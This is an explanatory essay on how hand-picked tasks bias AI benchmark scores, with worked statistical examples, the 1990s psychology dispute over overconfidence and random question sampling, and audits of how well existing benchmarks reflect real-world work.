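# Representative task sampling as a correction for selection bias in AI evaluation

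## How the choice of tasks distorts a test, and what sampling is meant to repair

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing what an AI model can do, with a rule for scoring the results. It includes only a small fraction of the tasks that people might give a model, so somebody has to choose them, and the choice often depends on how well the model does. A critic may try prompt after prompt until the model gets the date of a holiday wrong, and then publish that prompt. This is *failure hunting*, looking for tasks that a model gets wrong and reporting those. A vendor may have the model build forty small games and show the best three at a launch event. This is *showcase selection*, reporting tasks or runs in which a model did well. The critic and the vendor can both be truthful, but their audiences still learn little about how often the model succeeds. The reason is *selection bias*, the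 error that arises when a task's chance of entering the test or the report depends on how the model does on it.

Representative task sampling is a proposed correction for selection bias. Evaluators first define the body of work they want to know about, then draw the test tasks from it at random, so that nobody's hopes for the model affect which tasks are selected. Survey statisticians have long sampled people the same way. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng compares it to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

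### Populations, frames and samples

The *population of tasks* is all the tasks for which evaluators want the result to hold, such as a year's digital work in accountancy. Nobody has a list of all these tasks, so evaluators draw from a *sampling frame*, a list or other source such as the job tickets of one accounting firm. The frame omits any work the firm does not log, and evaluators cannot recover that work by sampling carefully from the frame.

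The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project that ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to an open-source library had by then written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent resolved nine. The project did not select statements from the list, but the list itself contained only what contributors had happened to formalise, including variants and sub-parts. The rate of nine in 353 may therefore differ a good deal from the rate for Erdős's questions in general.

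The *inclusion probability* of a task is the chance that it enters the test. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all possible samples that contain the task (*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, 2026). Suppose an evaluator draws two tasks from a frame of four, with all six pairs equally likely. Each task belongs to three of the six pairs, so its inclusion probability is one half.

In a *probability sample*, every task in the frame has a known inclusion probability above zero. The probabilities need not be equal. An evaluator who draws 50 tickets at random from each month of the accounting firm's log has a probability sample, even if March holds three times as many tickets as August. A *purposive sample* is chosen by judgement, to look typical or to cover set categories, and its inclusion probabilities are unknown. For example, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's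 benchmark from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and he admits that another mathematician would have made a different list.

Few AI benchmarks choose their tasks at random. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling at least in part, including 7.0% that used it exclusively. Another 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were easy to get, which can bias scores unintentionally. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Because it bans calculators, its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

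### The target: success weighted by share of the work

One overall score hides how a model's performance varies across kinds of task, so evaluators often want a *capability profile*, which gives the model's success rate or estimated ability for each kind. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 233 computer tasks into six groups. It reports that on text tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% when one step was enough, 82.8% when the task took several steps, and 70.6% when it took both several steps and tools.

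Each entry in such a profile ought to estimate a definite quantity. Write s(t) for the model's chance of success on task t, and w(t) for the share of the work in that field that t makes up, with the shares adding up to one. The target is then

average success over the population = Σ w(t) × s(t),

where the sum runs over every task in the population. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) draws the same line for AI benchmarks, between the mix of task kinds that an evaluator cares about and the mix that the test happens to contain. A plain average over a picked set counts each picked task once and every other task not at all. It will be right on average if tasks enter in proportion to w, or if the model does equally well on everything. When the picker has an eye on s, there is no reason to expect either.

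Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of routine tasks and 30% of tricky ones in any field. Tricky tasks make up 10% of coding and 40% of scheduling. The model's true success rate is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5% in coding and 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69% in scheduling. The model really is 19.5 points better at coding, entirely because of the mix of tasks.

| What enters the test | Coding | Scheduling | Coding minus scheduling |
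|---|---|---|---|
| All the work in both fields | 88.5% | 69% | 19.5 points |
| Only tricky tasks | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Only routine tasks | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Routine coding, tricky scheduling | 95% | 30% | 65 points |
| Tricky coding, routine scheduling | 30% | 95% | −65 points |
| Random draws from each field | about 88.5% | about 69% | about 19.5 points |

A critic who tests only tricky tasks and a promoter who tests only routine ones will disagree about how well an AI performs, but both will miss the gap between coding and scheduling. The error grows when people choose tasks differently in the two fields. If they test routine coding tasks and tricky scheduling tasks, the gap comes out at 65 points, more than three times its true size. If they do the reverse, scheduling looks like the stronger field. This can happen without bad faith, simply because programmers like to post their successes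 while office staff post their complaints.

Random sampling gives the true gap, apart from chance error. With 200 tasks from each field, the estimate would fall within about 8 points of the true 19.5 in 19 tests out of 20.

Random sampling does not determine how much weight each task should get. The figures above weight all tasks equally. If a tricky coding task takes five times as long as a routine one, tricky work fills about 36% of a coder's hours, and weighting by hours lowers the success rate from 88.5% to about 72%. Both figures are correct, but an employer who pays by the hour may well care more about the second, so an evaluator has to decide which one to estimate before drawing any tasks.

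### Why a bigger test does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the error. Count every task equally, and let R be 1 for a task that enters the test and 0 for one that stays out. The plain average over the picked tasks equals the population mean of R × s divided by the population mean of R. Subtract the true mean of s and rearrange, and what remains is

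error = covariance of R and s ÷ share of tasks picked.

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It equals the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Say there are 1,000 coding tasks, 100 of them tricky, and only the tricky ones enter the test. The mean of R × s is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, and the product of the two means is 0.1 × 0.885 = 0.0885. The covariance is therefore −0.0585. Dividing by 0.1, the share of tasks that entered, gives −58.5 points, which is the drop from 88.5% on all tasks to 30% on the tricky ones. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the tasks were picked. In a simple random draw, a task's chance of entering doesn't depend on s, so the covariance is zero on average.

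The same error equals the product of three terms: the correlation between R and s, the standard deviation of s, and √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share picked. This form shows how a tiny correlation can produce a large error. Meng estimates that in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, the third term is close to 10 and the standard deviation close to 0.5. The error is then about 2.5 points, the same size as the typical error of a random sample of 400 people.

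Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, ran a comparable experiment on chatbot responses. They used PRISM, a dataset in which users rated every response they received, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which a response the user had rejected was about twice as likely to be included as one the user had chosen. Users rated chosen responses 81.7 out of 100 on average and rejected ones 54.1, so the samples overrepresented poor responses, much as samples collected by someone looking for failures would. When the samples held 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion was only about 0.03 in magnitude. Even so, the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

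An evaluator who knows each task's inclusion probability, meaning its chance of being selected for the test, can correct for even deliberate oversampling. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics and the baseline used by Kawano and colleagues, divides each sampled result by that probability. Suppose a system succeeds on 30% of 100 tricky coding tasks and 95% of 900 routine ones, and an evaluator tests all the tricky tasks and a random 100 of the routine ones. The expected plain average is 62.5%. But the inclusion probability is 1 for each tricky task and 1/9 for each routine one, so the estimator counts the 30 successes on tricky tasks once and the expected 95 on routine tasks nine times. This gives 885 successes in 1,000 tasks, or the correct rate of 88.5%. Weighting cannot correct a vendor's demonstration in which tricky tasks had no chance of being selected.

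### How picking happens in practice

Evaluators often select for failures unintentionally, through routine procedures. Kawano and colleagues point out that the conversations that reach a human grader are often those that drew a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. Looking for failures deliberately can also be useful, because engineers have to find faults before they can repair them. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to include items that probe known weaknesses, such as the same question in several phrasings. But the failure rate on those items should not be taken as the failure rate in ordinary use.

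Showcase selection has been easiest to see in research mathematics. Announced solutions are, in Adamczewski and Bloom's phrase, "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders learn which problems AI solved but seldom how many it attempted. In early 2026, AI solutions to Erdős problems were going viral. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a new database of AI attempts at these problems, which showed a success rate of 1 to 2%, though models were much weaker then than they are now.

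Since then some developers have begun to report denominators. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promises statistics on the number of problems attempted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the results form 372 groups and the model had received about 4,000 problems. This is an improvement, but 372 in 4,000 is not a success rate, because a group of results is not the same unit as a problem. The number of attempts also does not show how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) raises a similar objection to another ratio, 13 of 700 Erdős conjectures. The 13 include answers found in existing literature, and the 700 were labelled "open" in a database without independent checks.

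The choice of which attempts to count can by itself change a score substantially. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model one attempt per conjecture, at no more than $300 per attempt, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68. They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. If any successful attempt counts, the total rises to 5 of 68, at a computing cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. They publish both figures but treat only the first as a score, whereas someone promoting the model could have published only the five successes.

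*Adversarial filtering* means building a test by removing the tasks that some reference model already solves. Liu and colleagues dropped every single-step task that Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, solved in all three trials. The aim was reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But the filter makes a task's inclusion depend on whether one model solved it, and it applied only to single-step tasks. For other tasks, they relied on the source benchmarks' difficulty labels where available. On multimodal tasks, GPT-6 Astra scores 70.0% on the single-step group and 94.2% on the multi-step group. Adding steps is unlikely to make tasks easier, so the groups probably differ in difficulty for other reasons. The uneven filter may be one of them, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much it contributed.

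### What each remedy can and cannot do

Sampling determines which tasks enter a test, but a company that draws its tasks at random can still run the test five times and publish only the best run. *Preregistration*, which means recording a study's tasks, models, scoring and analysis, with a date, before seeing results, is meant to address this selective reporting. It doesn't protect against a bad choice of tasks. An evaluator could preregister a test made up only of tricky tasks, follow the plan exactly, and truthfully report 30% for coding and 30% for scheduling.

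*Item response models* account for task difficulty by estimating it together with each model's ability. Given results from enough other models on the same tasks, such an analysis could show that 95% on routine coding and 30% on tricky scheduling fit a single level of ability, and that the 65-point gap is therefore an artefact. It could not produce the figures of 88.5% and 69%, because those also depend on how much of each field is tricky, which someone has to find out by studying the work itself.

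For any test that uses these methods, whether GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks by professionals in 44 occupations, or a trial on one institute's own projects, evaluators have to ask whether the capability profile is less distorted than hand-picking would make it. They also have to ask about *difficulty coverage*, or how well the test represents each level of difficulty, including rare hard tasks. A faithful sample of ordinary work consists mostly of ordinary tasks. Of 200 random coding tasks in the example, about 20 would be tricky, and a success rate from 20 tasks is uncertain by some 20 points either way. If a kind of task turns up once in 1,000, a random draw of 200 will miss it about four times in five. Evaluators can oversample hard tasks at known probabilities and weight the results afterwards, but only if they can tell which tasks are hard before they draw, and only for tasks in the sampling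 frame.

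## The overconfidence dispute in psychology: an earlier trial of representative sampling

In the 1990s two groups of psychologists disagreed about whether people overrate their knowledge or only appeared to because experimenters asked misleading questions. Both groups tested people on randomly drawn questions but still disagreed about what the results meant. The idea of drawing questions at random came from an older argument about how to design experiments.

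### Brunswik's argument for sampling situations

Egon Brunswik, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, until his death in 1955, accused his fellow psychologists of a double standard. They chose participants carefully so that their findings would hold for people in general, but they picked the situations those participants faced more or less at will. His student Kenneth Hammond gives an example in *Representative Design* (1998). To find out how well people judge the character of others, a psychologist would recruit up to several hundred judges but often have them all assess the same person. Such an experiment can support conclusions only about how people in general judge that one person.

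Brunswik thought the situations used in an experiment mattered because people adapt to the surroundings they live in, where one thing usually predicts another only roughly. The standard experiment varies one or two factors and holds the rest fixed, so it can present combinations that hardly ever occur outside the laboratory. He compared such an experiment to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". His remedy was *representative design*, in which the experimenter defines the population of situations to which the findings should apply and then, preferably, draws situations from it at random (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, 2004). Brunswik regarded quotas and similar methods as a primitive substitute for random sampling, and doubted that anyone could cover a whole population.

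Brunswik tried the method himself in a study published in 1944. For four weeks an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments, 180 in all, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object was in view. The experimenter then made a separate estimate for comparison and measured the object. The objects depended on what the student happened to be looking at that day, so neither of them had chosen objects for being easy or hard to judge. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, points out that a study with a single participant can support valid conclusions about that participant's ability. It can't support conclusions about other people, and Brunswik conceded that he had never precisely defined the population of objects.

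Few psychologists followed Brunswik. Hammond reports two main objections: that sampling situations is too difficult, and that experimenters have no need to generalise because they only want to test a hypothesis under conditions of their own choosing. Even Brunswik's followers seldom used his preferred method. Dhami and colleagues examined 74 studies of human judgement in his tradition and found that 12 (16%) had drawn real cases at random, about the same share as Bean and colleagues found among language model benchmarks. Most of the other studies used invented cases, usually built by crossing every value of one feature with every value of the others, which removes the natural correlations that Brunswik wanted to keep.

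### Overconfidence and the charge of misleading questions

In a typical overconfidence experiment, people answer a series of questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and state how sure they are of each answer, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. *Overconfidence* is their mean confidence minus the percentage of answers they get right. By 1990 it had appeared in many experiments, and neither warnings nor rewards had done much to reduce it. Psychologists proposed various faults in reasoning as the cause, such as searching memory mainly for evidence that supports the answer already chosen.

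Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence to the questions people were asked. They assumed that people who don't know an answer rely on a clue that has worked well for them before. One such clue to the size of a West German city was whether it had a football team in the top division. Among cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, when only one city in a pair had a team, that city was the larger one in 91% of cases. Someone who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% sure, and that confidence is justified when the pairs are drawn at random.

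Now suppose a quizmaster has 100 such pairs and uses only the nine in which the clue misleads and nine of the others. The same person is still 91% sure of each answer but gets only half right, which makes them 41 points overconfident without any fault in their reasoning. This is the same selection bias as in AI evaluation.

Gigerenzer and colleagues thought that general-knowledge tests were full of such questions. A test might ask whether New York or Rome lies farther north, because almost everyone wrongly answers New York, but it would be unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. They knew of no earlier study of confidence that had defined a class of questions and drawn a random sample from it. Peter Juslin and his colleagues at Uppsala University were developing a similar explanation at the time. As Juslin, Winman and Olsson recount in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence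 Research* (2000), they thought experimenters could choose misleading questions without meaning to, because surprising facts are more noticeable and so more likely to end up in a test.

### The 1991 experiments

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the idea on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. Each student answered two sets of questions. The selected set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the other set, the researchers listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. Each of the 2,080 pairs that the 65 cities could form therefore had the same chance of being included, about 14%. But the 300 questions were less informative than 300 separately drawn pairs, because each sampled city appeared in 24 of them.

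A second experiment used 97 new students and a new random draw of 21 cities, which made 210 pairs.

| Questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, selected | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Experiment 2, selected | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 points |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 points |

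Overconfidence disappeared on the random pairs in the first experiment and fell by more than four fifths in the second. In the first experiment, the researchers also warned half of the students about overconfidence and offered half of the students a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance. Neither the warning nor the prize reduced overconfidence, so changing the questions had a far larger effect than the usual remedies.

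The students also estimated how many answers they had got right in each block of 50. On the selected questions they were off by only about one answer on average, even though their confidence in single answers was much too high. On the city pairs they underestimated their score by about nine. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people judge a single answer by what they know about cities, but judge a whole test by their experience of tests, which tend to be tricky.

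One objection was that the two sets also differed in subject matter. To check this, the researchers took 50 city questions that had proved as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge questions, and found similar overconfidence on them. They concluded that selection mattered and subject didn't. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that overconfidence depends on difficulty alone, because they had picked those city questions for the low percentage of students who answered them correctly, which guaranteed low accuracy.

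### The reply: the random questions were easier

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky made this objection in 1992. Psychologists already knew of the *hard–easy effect*, in which people tend to be overconfident on sets of questions where they get fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets. The students in the first experiment got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the selected ones. In a passage that Juslin and colleagues quote, Griffin and Tversky argue that the difference in overconfidence "could be entirely due to the difficulty effect".

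They had their own explanation of why difficulty matters, which Tversky summarises in *Decision Under Conflict* (1992). People respond to how striking evidence is and pay too little attention to how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation, for example, impresses them even if its writer has little credibility. Their confidence is too high when the evidence is striking but unreliable, and too low when it is reliable but unremarkable. If this is right, random sampling cannot eliminate overconfidence, because the error is in how people weigh evidence.

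Griffin and Tversky also drew pairs of US states at random and asked people which state ranked higher in population, voting rate or education level. For population, people were right 68% of the time and 75% confident. For voting rates and education levels, they were right only about half the time. They were overconfident on all three measures, and more so on the two harder ones (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, 1996).

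Brenner and colleagues, who included Tversky, then turned to about 25 data sets that Juslin and two co-workers had assembled, all based on random sampling. Overall, average confidence matched accuracy well. But people were overconfident in all five sets where they got 65% or less right, by 7 points on average, and underconfident in all four sets where they got more than 78% right, by 5 points on average. An average gap near zero between confidence and accuracy could therefore hide opposite errors on hard and easy sets. Brenner and colleagues accepted that a test full of surprising questions would produce spurious overconfidence, but denied that random sampling reduced overconfidence any further once difficulty was taken into account.

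They also doubted that anyone could define the population of questions that makes up a meaningful field of knowledge. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, describes an experiment from around 1990 that shows how much this definition can matter. He asked Austrian students which of two US cities was larger. Ten students who saw random pairs from the 75 cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants were right 72.3% of the time and 70.7% confident, so they were slightly underconfident. Another ten who saw random pairs from the 32 cities with more than 400,000 inhabitants were right only 61.5% of the time but 73.6% confident, which is 12.1 points of overconfidence.

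Each set was drawn at random from a clearly defined list, but the arbitrary choice of where to cut off the list was enough to make overconfidence appear or disappear. Cities paired from the shorter list tended to be closer in rank, and so harder to tell apart, though their names were more familiar. Each group had only ten students, but 40 other students in the same experiment, who saw controlled mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar cities, showed a similar difference between the two lists. The result is also more persuasive because a co-author of the 1991 paper reported it even though it counts against that paper's prediction.

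### Attempts to separate sampling from difficulty

The next step was to keep the sampling method fixed and change only the difficulty. If hand-picking caused overconfidence, a hard random set should show no more of it than an easy one. Hoffrage first tried this with 56 students in Konstanz, who compared 100 pairs of German cities and 100 pairs of US cities. He expected the US pairs to be much harder, but the students got 75.7% of the German pairs and 76.0% of the US pairs right, so he could not use the two sets to compare hard questions with easy ones.

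His second attempt used a list of 286 famous people. He asked 100 students in Salzburg which of two people was born earlier and which had lived longer. They were right 73.5% of the time on the birth questions and 57.1% on the age questions. Their overconfidence was 3.3 points on the birth questions and 5.2 points on the age questions, so a 16-point drop in accuracy added only about 2 points of overconfidence. Students in the second 1991 experiment got a similar 56.2% of the selected questions right, but their overconfidence was 15.4 points. The subject matter and the students were different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but difficulty alone did not seem to explain the high overconfidence on selected sets.

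Juslin and colleagues looked for a more general answer in a 2000 review. They gathered every available data set in which people answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and gave their confidence from 50% to 100%. They counted a set as representative only if its authors said they had defined a population and drawn from it at random. This left 35 representative sets and 95 selected ones.

| Mean across data sets | Selected | Representative |
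|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Size of the error, ignoring its direction | 10 points | 3 points |

Confidence was the same in both columns, and only accuracy differed. This would be expected if people judge each question by clues that usually work and the selected sets contain too many questions on which those clues fail. The last row is a partial answer to the objection from Brenner and colleagues. If the 1-point average had concealed large errors in opposite directions, the average size of the error would have been much more than 3 points.

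These averages don't separate the effect of sampling from that of difficulty, because the representative sets were easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared the 12 representative sets that had less than 70% correct to the 29 selected sets with the same percentage correct. People got 65% right in both groups, but their overconfidence averaged 10 points on the selected sets and 5 points on the representative ones, each with a margin of about 2 points. So selection increased overconfidence even at equal difficulty, contrary to what Brenner and colleagues had claimed. But people were still noticeably overconfident on hard questions that had been randomly sampled, so Gigerenzer and colleagues had also claimed too much.

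Juslin and colleagues argued that much of this remainder came from the way researchers measure overconfidence. One problem is the scale. People who are guessing get half the answers right, so they should report 50% confidence, but that is the lowest the scale allows, and any error in reporting it can only be upwards. The other problem is that overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a chance error in measured accuracy changes both how hard the questions look and how overconfident people look. This can produce a hard–easy effect even when people's confidence matches their true accuracy. Suppose both are 75%. If people happen to score 70% on one set of questions, the set looks hard and they look overconfident by 5 points. If they happen to score 80% on another, it looks easy and they look underconfident by 5 points.

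To remove the second problem, they measured accuracy on some of the questions in a set and overconfidence on the rest. They applied this correction and one for the scale to the 17 representative sets from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, each 10-point fall in accuracy went with about 6 more points of overconfidence. Afterwards it went with 2 more points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They advise caution about these estimates because each correction rests on assumptions. Their laboratory had also supplied nearly half of the representative sets in the review, and the studies differed in many ways besides how their questions were chosen. The comparison at equal difficulty is stronger evidence because it didn't need these corrections.

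### Where the dispute ended

Neither side persuaded the other. In 1997 the psychologist Gideon Keren wrote that enough studies had found overconfidence with carefully randomised questions to establish that it was real. Juslin and colleagues quoted this verdict to dispute it, maintaining that two-choice knowledge questions gave hardly any support for a bias in how people think. They allowed that such biases might operate in other tasks, and accepted that people are more overconfident when asked for a range that should contain some number, such as a city's population. Harvey (1997) concluded that no single theory could account for everything that influences confidence.

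Later authors questioned what the experiments had measured. Moore and Healy found that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three things, including overestimating one's score and believing oneself better than others. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that even rational people's confidence often won't match their accuracy. A mismatch alone therefore can't show that people are overconfident. Researchers would first have to work out how large a mismatch to expect from a rational person taking the same test.

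### The lesson for test design

Gigerenzer and colleagues changed the way they drew their questions, and accuracy rose from 53% to 72%. The same can easily happen with an AI benchmark. Suppose a model scores 40% on tasks that a critic picked and 75% on a random sample of office work. The rise doesn't show that the second test is unbiased, because a promoter could have produced it by picking easy tasks. Only the way the evaluator drew the tasks can show that the bias is gone.

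The difference in difficulty is not a problem if the evaluator only wants to know the model's average success on a year's office work. If most of that work is easy, an accurate average should be high. The difference is a problem if the evaluator wants to explain a result, for example by claiming that a model is inherently worse at scheduling than at coding, or that a low score on an older benchmark was due to biased selection. The evaluator then has to vary the difficulty while keeping the sampling method fixed, as Hoffrage did, compare selected and random sets of equal difficulty, as Juslin and colleagues did, or adjust for difficulty statistically. The second approach needs a lot of data. Juslin and colleagues started with 130 data sets and found only 12 that were both random and hard. An evaluator with one hand-picked benchmark and one random sample can't tell from the scores alone whether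 selection or difficulty explains a gap between them. Psychologists had the same problem in 1991, when they found a large difference between two sets of questions.

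## Two audits of how far existing benchmarks are from representative

An auditor can judge how representative a benchmark is by examining how its builders chose the tasks or how well the tasks match the work in question. Bean and colleagues examined task selection in their November 2025 review. Four months later, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared the tasks in agent benchmarks with the jobs Americans hold. In an agent benchmark, a model works through a task step by step, for example in a web browser.

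### How benchmark builders choose tasks

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing published between 2018 and 2024. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. The search missed benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, so the results describe academic practice better than industry practice.

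The 17.1% of benchmarks that used some random sampling include those that sampled randomly within each category of task. *Convenience sampling*, which means using whatever data is easy to get, was more common. Bean and colleagues report that 27.0% of benchmarks used it, but elsewhere they add this figure to the 12.3% that used only convenience sampling, which would make the total 39.3%. The most common method, used in 55.2% of benchmarks, was to define a range of tasks and then pick items from it strategically (*purposive sampling*). The percentages overlap because many builders combined methods. They are also less precise than the decimals suggest, because when reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

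Even the 17.1% may overstate how representative benchmarks are, because the draw only had to be random within a task space the builder had defined. In one example, the builders sampled informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to test how well models rewrite them in academic prose. Such a sample can represent the passages in that database, but not the drafts people ask a chatbot to improve.

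The AIME contest, whose setters keep the arithmetic simple, shows how convenience sampling can bias a score even when nobody chooses problems with the model in mind. Simple arithmetic helps language models as well as students, so the test tends to contain problems that a model can solve. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with convenient numbers and 60% of problems with awkward ones, and its users bring equal amounts of both. Its true success rate is 75%, but a test made from AIME papers would give 90%. The gap would probably be smaller for a model that can run code for arithmetic, so the same questions can be badly biased for one set-up and nearly fair for another.

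Synthetic examples raise a similar problem. Bean and colleagues found them in 47.5% of the benchmarks and warned that using them to enlarge a test may make it less representative. If a language model writes 1,000 variations on 50 hand-picked problems, the larger test still has whatever was unusual about the 50. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a person's question into a working database query.

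### Mapping agent tasks to American jobs

Wang and colleagues collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. They sorted the tasks using two classifications from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. One has 23 families of occupations, such as legal or management, which they call domains. The other has 41 general work activities, such as getting information, which they call skills. OpenAI's GPT-5 read each task and listed every domain and skill it involved, so one task could count towards several.

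To save money, they mapped only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. For most large benchmarks they stopped at about 300, once further batches added few new categories. Three benchmarks, ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, hold about two thirds of all the tasks, so a full count would mostly describe those three. Stopping at about 300 instead gives a benchmark with 17,000 tasks about the same influence on the results as one with 300.

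People then checked a sample of GPT-5's choices. The main text describes two annotators checking 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. An appendix instead describes three graduate students checking 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Many disagreements involved vague tasks such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing. The students judged answers GPT-5 had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had sorted the tasks themselves.

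By far the largest share of benchmark tasks fell in the computer and mathematical domain, which Wang and colleagues say accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the benchmark tasks and legal work 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of the tasks O*NET lists for management are digital, as are 70% of those for legal work. These estimates count task descriptions rather than time spent.

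An error rate near 10% could not plausibly explain computing's lead, but it leaves the smallest shares uncertain. If GPT-5 wrongly labelled one task in 300 as legal, that would account for the entire 0.3% legal share.

The 7.6% figure looks too high. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). Wang and colleagues may have counted only digital work, or they may have counted some jobs more than once because O*NET divides certain occupations more finely than the official statistics do. With the official figure, benchmarks overrepresent computing even more than Wang and colleagues claim.

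The audit also found that benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which make up only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment by its calculation. These percentages are shares of a total divided among 41 skills, not the proportion of workers who need each skill. To calculate them, the audit multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by how important O*NET rates each skill there. An even division would give each skill 2.4%, so working with computers is about average and getting information is above average. The result still shows that benchmarks neglect other skills, especially dealing with people.

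### Coverage counts categories, not proportions

Wang and colleagues measure the breadth of a benchmark by its *coverage*:

coverage = number of categories that at least one task touches ÷ number of categories in the classification.

Together the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 domains (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, covers 13.0% of domains, while GDPval covers 47.8% and has the highest skill coverage of any single benchmark, at 58.5%.

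Coverage can show that a kind of work is missing, but not whether the rest appears in proportion. Legal work counts as covered with 0.3% of the tasks, and computing counts the same with far more. Suppose a builder writes 179 programming tasks and adds one task from each of the other 21 groups in the official job statistics. This test of 200 tasks has 100% coverage. Another builder draws 200 tasks at random, in proportion to the number of jobs in each group. Farming, fishing and forestry has 0.3% of jobs, so the random draw misses it about 55% of the time. When that happens, the representative test has lower coverage than the test made up almost entirely of programming.

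The measure also depends heavily on what counts as covering a category. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 work activities and finds that they cover only 24, compared with 35 in the audit, which looked at far fewer benchmarks. Its list for "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 entries, but nine are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that doesn't involve caring for anyone. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) warns that a benchmark named after a whole profession may sample only a small part of its work.

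Evaluators could partly repair the proportions by reweighting. If management has 7.2% of jobs and 1.4% of the tasks, each management task could count about five times as much. But reweighting can't help with the ten domains that have no tasks, and it would make the result for legal work depend on very few tasks. It also corrects only the balance between domains, so if a builder picked the management tasks because they were easy to grade, reweighting would increase the influence of that selection bias about fivefold.

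### Jobs, wages or hours

Reweighting requires deciding how much each kind of work should count. The table compares the benchmark shares from the audit with official shares of jobs. Its last column multiplies the number of jobs in each group by the group's average pay, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| Occupational group | Benchmark tasks | Jobs | Wages |
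|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | largest share | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

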